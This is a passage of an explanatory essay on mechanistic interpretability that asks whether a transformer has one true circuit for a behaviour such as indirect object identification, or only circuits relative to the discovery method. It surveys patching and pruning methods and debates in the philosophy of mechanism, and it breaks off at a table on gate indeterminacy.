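# Whether a Neural Network Contains One True Mechanism for a Behaviour, or Only Circuits Relative to a Method

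## Circuits and what it would mean for one to be the true one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well, but the people who train it mostly do not know what steps the weights carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering those steps as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose a function for each part and then test the proposal. In language models the result is usually a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections to which researchers attribute one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name.

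Papers often call such a finding "the circuit" for the behaviour, which suggests that the network has one mechanism and that a good enough method will find it. But the network might have several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, or the circuit researchers find might depend on the method they choose.

### The network as a graph

Almost all of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the model then uses the last vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). A head moves information from one token's position to another, while an MLP works on each position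 separately.

Most circuit research describes the transformer as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later components take their input from that total. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs.

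Because the total is a plain sum, an experimenter can change one earlier component's contribution to a single later component and leave the others' inputs alone. The model can therefore be treated as a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers study most, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it, partly because each head reads the stream through three separate inputs: its query and key, which set where the head attends, and its value, which sets what it copies. Any subset of those edges is a candidate circuit, and there are 2 to the power of 32,491 subsets, so no procedure can try them all.

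Analysts choose heads and MLPs as the units of a circuit because they are convenient. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components, since a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things.

### Removing parts and swapping them

An experimenter tests whether a part matters by disturbing it and watching the output. Ablation does this by removing the part's contribution. Zero ablation sets the part's activation (the value it outputs on a given input) to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampling replaces it with its value on another input.

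Activation patching, the general form of that last operation, copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved value, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. A shift shows that the patched part of the model carries information about which landmark is in question. The method does not detect parts that register only what both prompts share, such as the fact that the sentence is in English.

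Copying values between a clean run, whose prompt elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted run, whose prompt has been altered, tests different things depending on the direction. Copying a part's corrupted value into the clean run tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour breaks without the part's proper value. Copying its clean value into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, meaning whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy gates that these tests can disagree. In an AND gate, the output is right only when parts A and B both supply the right answer. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both, but restoring A alone does nothing while B is still corrupted. In an OR gate, A or B alone is enough. Restoring either one restores the behaviour, but corrupting only A changes nothing because B still supplies the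 answer, and the same holds in reverse, so a necessity test on single parts misses both.

For a whole circuit the main test is faithfulness: how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything else. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, every edge has a switch *i*, equal to 1 inside the circuit and 0 outside. Each component then receives the sum, over its incoming edges, of

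*i* · *z* + (1 − *i*) · *z*′

where *z* is what the earlier component outputs in the current run and *z*′ is what it outputs on the corrupted prompt. If the full model scores *b* on clean prompts and *b*′ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores *m*, its normalised faithfulness is (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′). A value of 1 means that nothing was lost. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that reach at least 0.85 with 1 to 2% of the edges.

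A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary components. Researchers check for minimality less often than readers might expect from the word "circuit". Heimersheim and Nanda write that practitioners typically claim to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one.

Researchers compare two circuits by computing their overlap, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number of edges in either. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share 500 have an overlap of 500/1,500, or one third. Circuits can overlap heavily and still differ in faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compared two discovery methods whose circuits both shared most of their components with circuits from direct patching experiments, but one method's circuits were still clearly less faithful on several tasks.

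### The standard example

Indirect object identification, or IOI, recurs throughout this literature. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because a simple procedure solves it: list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

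They worked backwards from the output, using a form of patching that isolates single paths, and identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Three classes explain most of the mechanism. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject) bring that information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". The Name Mover Heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary". The remaining classes include heads that lower the model's score for the correct answer and backup heads that take over the copying when an experimenter disables the Name Mover Heads.

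The circuit consists only of attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all their main experiments, although the model fails the task when every MLP after the first layer is knocked out. So even this famous circuit is relative to a choice of which parts of the model to examine.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. The circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, which makes it 87% faithful. Each head passed a minimality check, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original score. They also set a third criterion, completeness, to deal with redundancy. If a model has two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough, one alone would be perfectly faithful, but an account that mentions only one leaves out half of what the model uses. So they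 required the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike when any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The IOI circuit did well when the sets were drawn at random. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap between the circuit and the model rose to 3.09, nearly the whole original effect.

Later in the same paper, Wang and colleagues compare their circuit with a cruder one that leaves out the backup heads and the opposing heads. The cruder circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the published one, so it would have been the better choice on faithfulness alone. They preferred the larger circuit because it held up better when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, though the two did about equally badly under the targeted search.

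### How programs choose the edges

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described a routine common to several such studies. Researchers pick a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decide on the units, then patch repeatedly until only the parts that matter are left. Their program, ACDC, automates the patching and leaves the earlier decisions to the researcher. It works back from the output towards the input, substituting the corrupted value at each edge and measuring how much the model's predictions change. The measure is KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

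This procedure is greedy, meaning it never revisits a decision. If two parts, A and B, can each do the same job alone, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The circuit it returns therefore contains only one of the two, and the order of testing decides which. Conmy and colleagues report that the order affected the result in one of their experiments.

Testing edges one at a time is slow. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects together using only two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. EAP scores each edge by multiplying the change in its activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in that activation. It then keeps the *k* edges with the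 largest scores. The estimates are rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27).

One source of error is that the gradient can be flat at the clean input even when a full swap would change the output a lot. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs (five in their experiments), so it can still detect an edge whose gradient is flat at one of the two inputs.

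*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) evaluates edges together instead of scoring each one separately. Its method, Edge Pruning, gives every edge a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its corrupted and clean values. Gradient descent adjusts all the coefficients together, keeping the predictions close to the full model's while pushing most coefficients towards 0. A cut-off then determines which edges to keep. On a varied version of IOI, this gave a circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's, at equal faithfulness. The larger circuit may have contained surplus edges, or the two methods may have found different solutions, and we can't determine which from edge counts.

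*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) presents DiscoGP, which also uses gradient descent to choose what to keep, selecting individual weights as well as edges. Its training objective rewards a circuit for being small, for giving the full model's answers, and for leaving the rest of the model performing at chance when the circuit is removed. Unlike the other programs, DiscoGP sets a discarded edge to zero instead of to a corrupted value.

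Researchers disagree about that last choice. Yu and colleagues argue that patched-in values still carry much of the original information, and they report that well-known circuits perform almost at random when run alone. Wang and colleagues had found zero ablation noisy, and pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value because later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as if it were constant. To some extent, the two groups are looking for different things. Researchers who use patching look for the parts that account for the difference between two prompts, with everything the prompts share left in place, while those who use zeroing look for parts that can do the whole job alone. A later paper calls a subgraph that can work alone a "sheaf".

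### How "a circuit" became "the circuit"

The modern use of "circuit" comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", whose nodes were features (meaningful directions in a layer's activations) rather than attention heads. Although they defined "a" circuit, in a specific case they wrote of "the circuit constructing the curve detectors", from which they said one could read an algorithm directly. They had some reason to write "the", because they had looked for a second cause of the detectors' firing and saw no sign of one, though they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

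Research on language models continued the habit of referring to "the circuit" for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues used "a Circuit" in their title and called their main section "Discovering the Circuit". Conmy and colleagues asked whether a method finds the subgraph that matches "the underlying algorithm implemented by the neural network". Hanna and colleagues summarised the common usage of "circuit" as "the minimal computation subgraph" that is faithful to the model's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites "the IOI circuit" and "the induction circuit" as standard expressions, and observes that discovery methods typically produce one subgraph and stop.

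In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) reject an assumption that they attribute to much of the field and call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. It holds that a given function in a network is "implemented by a unique, or near-unique, internal mechanism" with a privileged place in the structure. A material is anisotropic if its properties vary with direction, as wood splits more easily along the grain. The hypothesis is that a network's functions are likewise concentrated in particular places.

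The phrases Chen and colleagues quote are weak evidence that researchers assume a single true circuit. Wang and colleagues wrote of "an induced subgraph" responsible for the task, which leaves room for others, though the choice of "an" proves little. The way researchers score their methods is better evidence. Conmy and colleagues took circuits from earlier papers as "canonical" and graded each method on how many of the canonical edges it recovered and how many others it included. This scoring would penalise a second, equally good circuit wherever it differed from the canonical one. Syed and colleagues scored methods in a similar way, while conceding that "human-found circuits are imperfect". Chen and colleagues also object to benchmarks that reward the smallest faithful circuit, but that objection seems to me too strong, because several circuits could be equally small.

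The hypothesis is also stronger than locality, the assumption that features and circuits sit in particular subsets of a model's components. A function could be local in that sense and still sit in two places. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists locality among the unspoken premises of interpretability.

### Four claims under one phrase

Someone who says that a model has one true circuit for a task may mean that only one subset of its edges passes the tests. They may mean that the mechanism is global, so the model produces the behaviour in the same way on every input that calls for it. They may mean that other models trained on similar data end up with the same mechanism. Or they may mean that the finding holds when the ablation, metric, units or search procedure changes. People switch between these claims without noticing, and evidence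 for one is often not evidence for the others.

A circuit that covers all inputs may not use the same mechanism on each one. Olah and colleagues describe an image model with separate pathways for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right, joined by later neurons that respond to either. A single subgraph covers every dog picture, but on any given picture one pathway produces most of the response. An analyst who pools all the images will report one circuit, but could report two after sorting them by direction.

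The claim about different models is called universality. Olah and colleagues stated it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" and called their support for it anecdotal. The strongest form of the claim would allow a periodic table of features, while in weaker forms only some lessons from one model apply to the next. Universality neither implies uniqueness nor follows from it. Each model could have exactly one mechanism, different from every other model's, or all models could contain the same three alternatives.

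Independence from method is the easiest of the four to misread. Disagreement between methods does not show that a network has many mechanisms, because some of the methods may be wrong. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly with one kind of patching but recovered the circuit perfectly when it patched in zeros. Agreement between methods also proves less than it appears to. EAP approximates the patching experiment that ACDC performs, so both are likely to miss whatever patching misses.

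One can also make the true circuit unique by definition. If a circuit must be complete in the sense of Wang and colleagues, then two redundant sub-circuits are parts of one larger circuit, and only the larger one is correct. This position is coherent, but nobody can check completeness in full, because the number of sets of components to remove grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. The complete circuit may also be too large to explain much.

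### Same parts or same computation

In all four claims, "same" can refer to parts or to computation. Two circuits have the same parts if they consist of the same components and edges. Overlap measures this kind of sameness. Two circuits perform the same computation if they carry out the same steps on the same intermediate quantities, wherever in the network this happens. Discovery programs return lists of edges, so they identify only parts. Conmy and colleagues leave the researcher to interpret what each part does, in a separate stage after the search.

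The IOI circuit shows that identifying a circuit's components is not enough to establish what they do. Researchers first described induction heads as copying. Having seen A followed by B, such a head raises the score of B when A appears again. In IOI, Wang and colleagues found that the output of these heads instead serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John". The S-Inhibition Heads pose a similar problem, since they transmit both the identity of the repeated name and its position. An account that mentioned only the name could list the same heads and edges as one that mentioned only the position.

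Different parts of a network can also perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a single copying task from prompts with common tokens and prompts with rare ones. The circuits had different edges but, as far as the tests showed, performed the same computation. Low overlap therefore shows that two circuits use largely different parts of the network, but further experiments are needed to show that the network computes its answer in two ways.

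The usual formal standard for those experiments is causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches its variables to places in the network, and checks that interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. Two circuits that both match the algorithm perform the same computation at that level of detail, but they may still differ at a finer one. In IOI, the Duplicate Token Heads and the induction heads both detect the repeated name, signalling that "John" has already occurred. They follow different procedures to do it, since the Duplicate Token Heads attend directly to the first "John" and the induction heads rely on the word after it.

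## Arguments from the philosophy of science for and against a single true mechanism

Philosophers were debating whether a system has one true mechanism long before anyone analysed the inside of a neural network, and most of their examples come from biology. Realists hold that a mechanism exists independently of the biologist's interests, while pluralists hold that several different descriptions of one system can be equally correct. The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest, and both now have defenders among people who write about neural networks.

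### Explanations that are already in the network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the most explicit realist case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the view that a network is an oracle that makes predictions without reasons. A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and they argue that learning these regularities creates structure inside the network. They use "structure" to mean compressibility. For example, an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions over an hour. A network's behaviour should likewise have a description much shorter than a list of its inputs and outputs.

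They call the ideal description of a network's internal steps, over some range of inputs, its ur-explanation, from the German prefix for "original". A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Formally, suppose the explanation implies the values *s*ᵢ at layer *i*, where the network's activations are *x*ᵢ. The explanation is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that *s*ᵢ is close to *x*ᵢ at every layer. This is stricter than the usual faithfulness score, which compares only final outputs. For example, two programs that sort a list by different procedures give the same output, but comparing their intermediate steps can tell them apart.

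The comparison makes sense only if activations represent something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three conditions for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to make the network misrepresent its input by patching the information in. In IOI, the signal that marks a name as repeated would meet these conditions if a simple classifier could read it from the activations, if removing it hurt performance, and if patching it into a prompt with no repeated name made the model act as though there were one.

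Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the ur-explanation is unique, based on the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. The original argument is that a theory's success in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. They argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They also argue that it would be a miracle for a researcher's explanation to predict the activations at every layer and hold up under intervention without roughly matching the ur-explanation.

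This is a reasonable argument that there is something to find, but it gives almost no separate support for the conclusion that there is only one such thing. If two different explanations predicted the activations equally well, the argument would support both equally. A complete record of the network's own arithmetic would also trivially get the best score on the layer-by-layer test, because it matches every activation perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this and reply that such a record is neither concise nor illuminating. But then the best explanation has to balance closeness to the activations against brevity, and their definition does not include a way to weigh the two.

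### Four conditions on a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They explain most of these terms by contrast.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself, which for a language model means the probabilities it assigns to the next token. This requirement excludes explanations of the larger system around the network, which may sample from those probabilities, call tools or combine several models. Explaining a system's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out is therefore not mechanistic interpretability in this sense.

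An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. The claim that a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen, has the right step-by-step form, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist. This condition excludes useful fictions and rules of thumb. One example given from machine learning is an account that explains a network's behaviour by the "efficiency" of its circuits, a hypothesised quantity.

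A causal-mechanistic explanation follows an unbroken chain from cause to effect. For example, a heated rod expands because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing. Correlations, such as those used to predict ice cream sales from shark attacks, do not qualify. Neither do explanations by purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood"), explanations that only cite a law ("the rod expanded because metals expand when heated"), or explanations that name real things but give no steps ("the cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms").

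An account is falsifiable, in the ordinary sense, if an experiment could count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not discuss the word separately, but this sense fits their complaint about "just-so stories" that happen to match a network's behaviour.

Any number of explanations could meet all four conditions, so someone who accepts the whole definition can still doubt that a network has only one mechanism.

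A better reason for realism is that researchers sometimes eliminate rival accounts. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how Olah and his collaborators did this with the curve detectors in an image model. To test whether the neurons responded only to a limited set of curved objects, the team showed the model synthetic images, and found that the neurons responded to curves whatever the fill or colour. One member of the team then set a network's weights by hand to implement the algorithm the team believed it had found, and the network's responses closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed.

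Philosophers of mechanism distinguish "how-possibly" accounts of how parts could produce a behaviour from "how-actually" accounts of how they do. A hand-built copy mainly supports a how-possibly account. This copy followed the structure of the trained weights, so it is better evidence of the actual mechanism than a copy designed from behaviour alone. But it could rule out a rival algorithm with the same responses only if someone had also built the rival and found that it fitted the weights less well.

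### The case against one true decomposition

Sharkey and colleagues describe one ambition of the field as "carving neural networks at their joints". The metaphor is Plato's, of a butcher who cuts an animal where it already divides. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that it relies on an unexamined assumption, which they call the One True Decomposition. They see no reason to think that a network has a single natural division into parts, independent of what someone wants to explain.

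One argument against a single true mechanism draws on the life sciences. An explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, but the firing has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no level is more mechanistic than the others. The same seems true of a transformer. An attention head that copies a name is one step in the IOI circuit, and the multiplications inside the head explain how it copies. Leaving those multiplications out does not make an account of the circuit less mechanistic.

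Williams and colleagues think the mistaken assumption that a network has one correct decomposition affects how researchers interpret their results. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Depending on the experimenter's choices, it may return one broad feature or several narrow ones. Researchers often treat this "feature splitting" as a defect because they expect one correct list of features. On the pluralist view, it may not be a defect. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different decompositions to be useful for controlling outputs, understanding generalisation and detecting deception.

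I think the analogy with cells and organs succeeds against anyone who says that one level of description is privileged. It is much weaker against someone who says that there is one correct account at each level, because biological levels fit inside one another. Narrow features can likewise subdivide a broad one without conflict, but the analogy does not cover two equally fine-grained lists of features that cut across each other. The proposed standards also depend on the network's real structure, because whether an intervention works depends on what the network does, whatever the researcher hoped to achieve.

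Realists agree with their opponents that useful explanations vary with the user. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to use it for. They quote approvingly Dmitry's Koan, the maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they accept an extended version that adds "and a given metric" for precision. They also note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and combine linearly. The two sides still disagree about whether all good explanations approximate a single target.

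### A mechanism is always a mechanism for something

The older literature on mechanisms has a position between these two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most authors now accept a minimal definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. This definition ties each mechanism to a phenomenon, and the philosopher Stuart Glennan argued that one cannot identify a mechanism without saying what it does, a point now called Glennan's Law. For example, an engine's intake valve belongs both to the mechanism that drives the car and to the one that makes the noise, though each mechanism also includes parts that are irrelevant to the other.

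For language models, this means that the name of a task is rarely enough to specify what needs explaining. Someone who studies IOI may want to know why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", or why it produces a name at all rather than "the". Parts of the model that detect that the sentence needs a name matter for the choice between "Mary" and "the", but they may raise both names' logits equally, in which case they don't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". A researcher who measures the difference between the two names' logits is therefore asking the narrower question, perhaps without intending to. The choice of corrupted prompt also narrows the question, so some choices that look like matters of technique are part of defining what is to be explained.

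Researchers cannot choose a phenomenon entirely as they like, because it has to exist, and they often revise their idea of it as they learn more. Someone who set out to explain "dog-head detection" in the image model with separate left-facing and right-facing pathways might end up with two things to explain. Garson's *The Functional Sense of Mechanism* defends a stricter limit. In the sense it describes, mechanisms serve functions, so there are no mechanisms for diseases, only disruptions of mechanisms that do something useful. A network's characteristic error would likewise have no circuit of its own, which would be awkward for anyone who wants to explain errors. The minimal definition avoids this result by not requiring a function.

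### Whether the method matters as well

Even if mechanisms are relative to a phenomenon that people choose, it does not follow that they are relative to the whole investigation, including the ablation and the search procedure. Similarly, a traveller chooses where a journey starts and ends, but its length does not depend on how the traveller measures it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view as common among philosophers of mechanism. On this view, our interests determine which phenomena we study, but once we have settled on one, there is an objective fact about which parts are relevant to it. The encyclopedia calls this combination perspectival realism.

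When two methods find different circuits for nominally the same task, a realist can attribute the difference to error, or suggest that the methods were applied to slightly different questions because they used different metrics or different corrupted prompts. Relativity to method is the further claim that the mechanism itself differs even when the question is the same and neither method is mistaken.

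To support that claim, one would need to add that passing a certain test is what makes something part of a mechanism. The best-known candidate is Carl Craver's mutual manipulability criterion, under which a part is a component of a mechanism if it lies within the system, if some ideal intervention on the part changes the phenomenon, and if some ideal intervention on the phenomenon changes the part. Interpretability researchers run similar tests when they ablate a head to see whether the behaviour changes, and vary the prompt to see whether the head's activity changes. If passing these tests were what made a head a component, using a different kind of ablation could change the network's mechanism.

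The criterion has problems as a definition, however. Craver offered it only as a sufficient condition, and he discussed parts that seem relevant but fail it. Redundant parts in a network, like the two inputs of an OR gate, can also fail it. An ideal intervention on the whole phenomenon is also hard to define, because it should change one thing at a time, but changing the behaviour of the whole also changes its parts. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed". For example, a new prompt alters activations throughout the network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many critics now regard the criterion as at best an account of the evidence for a part's relevance. Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich have since proposed that something is a component because it lies causally between the input and the output.

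If they are right, an ablation is an instrument that can measure inaccurately. Zeroing a head to measure the signal that varies between prompts also removes the head's constant average output, so a large effect may not reflect that signal. A realist can then attribute some disagreements between ablations to measurement error.

This still leaves the analyst with choices to make. Nearly every head in a transformer lies on some path from input to output, so a circuit defined by causal betweenness alone would include almost the whole network. The analyst must also choose how large a part's effect has to be for the circuit to include it, and the philosophical ideal of "all and only the relevant parts" does not specify this threshold.

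How a network is divided into parts is also partly up to us. Herbert Simon proposed that real parts are clusters whose elements interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside. If a network had such clusters, they would give it natural divisions, and algorithms exist that look for them. Simon expected to find them in evolved systems, because a system built from stable sub-units can survive interruption and damage. This reasoning may not apply to gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights together. Any clusters also might not coincide with heads or neurons.

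Choosing a cut-off or unit does not undermine realism if the researcher states the choice. For example, "Which heads change the logit difference by at least 1% under mean ablation?" has a definite answer. The choice becomes a problem when someone reports that answer as the mechanism for the task without mentioning the threshold.

### Compatible descriptions and rival ones

Having several correct descriptions of a network is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal example. It defines an interpretation of a circuit as a simpler causal model that abstracts the circuit and whose output stays within some error η of the circuit's output across the task. Every circuit has at least one interpretation, because it is trivially an interpretation of itself. Interpretations cannot be unique, because each depends on a chosen level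 of abstraction, and changing the level produces others.

We can describe how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI) at three or more levels of detail. The least detailed description is that the model outputs the name that occurs only once. A more detailed one is that it detects the repeated name, suppresses attention to it and copies the remaining name. A still more detailed one covers the individual heads and what each attends to. All three descriptions can be true together.

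In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) try to isolate the harmful kind of plurality. They call two explanations incompatible if they share an explanatory goal and a strategy for simplifying the network but differ on the algorithm or its location in the network. This definition excludes the plurality that Williams and colleagues defend, which comes from varying the goal or the level.

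A simple example is XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. Or it could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. The outputs are always the same, but the intermediate values differ. "A or B" and "A and B" are both true when both inputs are true and both false when both inputs are false, while "A but not B" and "B but not A" are false in both cases. The two accounts therefore give different intermediate steps, and neither is a more detailed version of the other.

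Méloux and colleagues found many such pairs in very small networks, all of which passed the field's tests. They held the strategy fixed, so different methods cannot explain the rivals. If one method already allows several answers, standardising the method would not leave only one. The problem would be worse still if, as an older philosophical worry holds, almost any physical system can be read as running almost any program.

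Their definition is slightly too broad. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the algorithm in different groups of neurons. But the network may do the calculation twice, in which case both explanations are true but incomplete. It could even run the two XOR procedures side by side. The explanations contradict each other only if at least one includes the claim that nothing else in the network does the calculation. Wang and colleagues tried to check this claim with their completeness test. A harmful plurality therefore also requires that no larger account could include both rivals as correct parts.

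### When the evidence cannot decide

There may be cases in which no evidence would settle the matter. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and Méloux and colleagues illustrate it with two formulations of classical mechanics. Consider a mass *m* at position *x* on a spring of stiffness *k*. The Lagrangian formulation starts from kinetic minus potential energy,

*L* = ½*mv*² − ½*kx*²

and uses the rule d/d*t*(∂*L*/∂*v*) = ∂*L*/∂*x*. For the spring this gives *m* d*v*/d*t* = −*kx*. The Hamiltonian formulation uses momentum *p* in place of velocity *v*, and starts from the total energy,

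*H* = *p*²/2*m* + ½*kx*²

The Hamiltonian formulation has two equations, d*x*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*x*, which give d*x*/d*t* = *p*/*m* and d*p*/d*t* = −*kx*. Combining them gives the same motion as before. Méloux and colleagues say that the two formulations posit different underlying entities, yet no experiment on the spring could favour one over the other.

The comparison with the spring is useful, but it may not fully support the conclusion drawn from it. A standard formula, *H* = *pv* − *L* with *p* = ∂*L*/∂*v*, converts one description of the spring into the other, and many people would say that both express the same theory. If rival explanations of a network could be translated into each other like this, having several would be harmless. The two XOR procedures can't be, because one set of intermediate values distinguishes situations that the other treats as identical.

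Networks also differ from springs in that an experimenter can inspect and change every activation. Stricter tests may therefore separate explanations that tie under today's tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest some, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. They doubt that simplicity will break the ties, and ask why one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. They also allow that some questions about networks are so hard to compute that the answer may stay underdetermined in practice.

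### Which aims require a unique answer

On a pragmatic view, it may not matter whether a network has one true mechanism, because an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this view without fully adopting it. They cite a dispute about distributed alignment search, a method that uses gradient descent to find where in a network's activations a proposed variable might be. Critics objected that intervening there can activate otherwise dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents how the network works. Defenders replied, in part, that the explanation still helps people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think that clarifying the aims resolves the dispute. It does settle whether the method is useful, but not the critics' question of what the network does when nobody is intervening.

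Some aims do not require a single true explanation. For example, if a researcher wants to push a model towards a certain answer and two different interventions both do so reliably, the researcher has little reason to care which one corresponds to the true mechanism.

Explanations that make the same predictions for familiar inputs may make different ones for unfamiliar inputs. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when it had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this mistake, but it became easy to explain once researchers found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words. Two explanations of CLIP could make the same predictions for every ordinary photograph but different ones for the labelled apple. Someone who wants to use such a model for airport security does not strictly need a unique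 explanation, as long as all the explanations that fit the evidence make the same predictions for the inputs that might turn up at an airport.

Removing a behaviour is harder still. A researcher trying to stop GPT-2 small from copying names could find a faithful circuit that omits the backup heads, disable that circuit's Name Mover Heads, and see that the model still copies names. The researcher would have to find all the mechanisms, so knowing which one was "true" would not help.

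## Proofs about how many algorithms one network implements

Philosophers have long asked what makes a physical system run one program and not another. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that a system runs a program if its states map onto the program's states, so that whenever the program moves to its next state, the system moves to the matching one. But Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost anything meets this condition.

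A rock warming in the sun passes through three different physical states in three seconds. If we label the first and third states "A" and the second "B", the rock has run a program that passes through the states A, B and A. With other labels, it has run a different program. Philosophers call this a triviality argument because it makes running a program trivial.

David Chalmers replied that the mapping must preserve the program's causal structure. The physical system must have a part for each component of the program's state, and those parts must influence one another as the program's rules require. The labels on the rock describe only what happened, not what would have happened if one part of the rock had been in a different state. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this reply compelling but ask whether a stronger triviality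 argument could overcome it, and for neural networks one can.

### One gate that computes two functions

A milder problem affects even systems with well-behaved parts. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate whose voltages are either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading with high as "true" | Reading with low as "true" |
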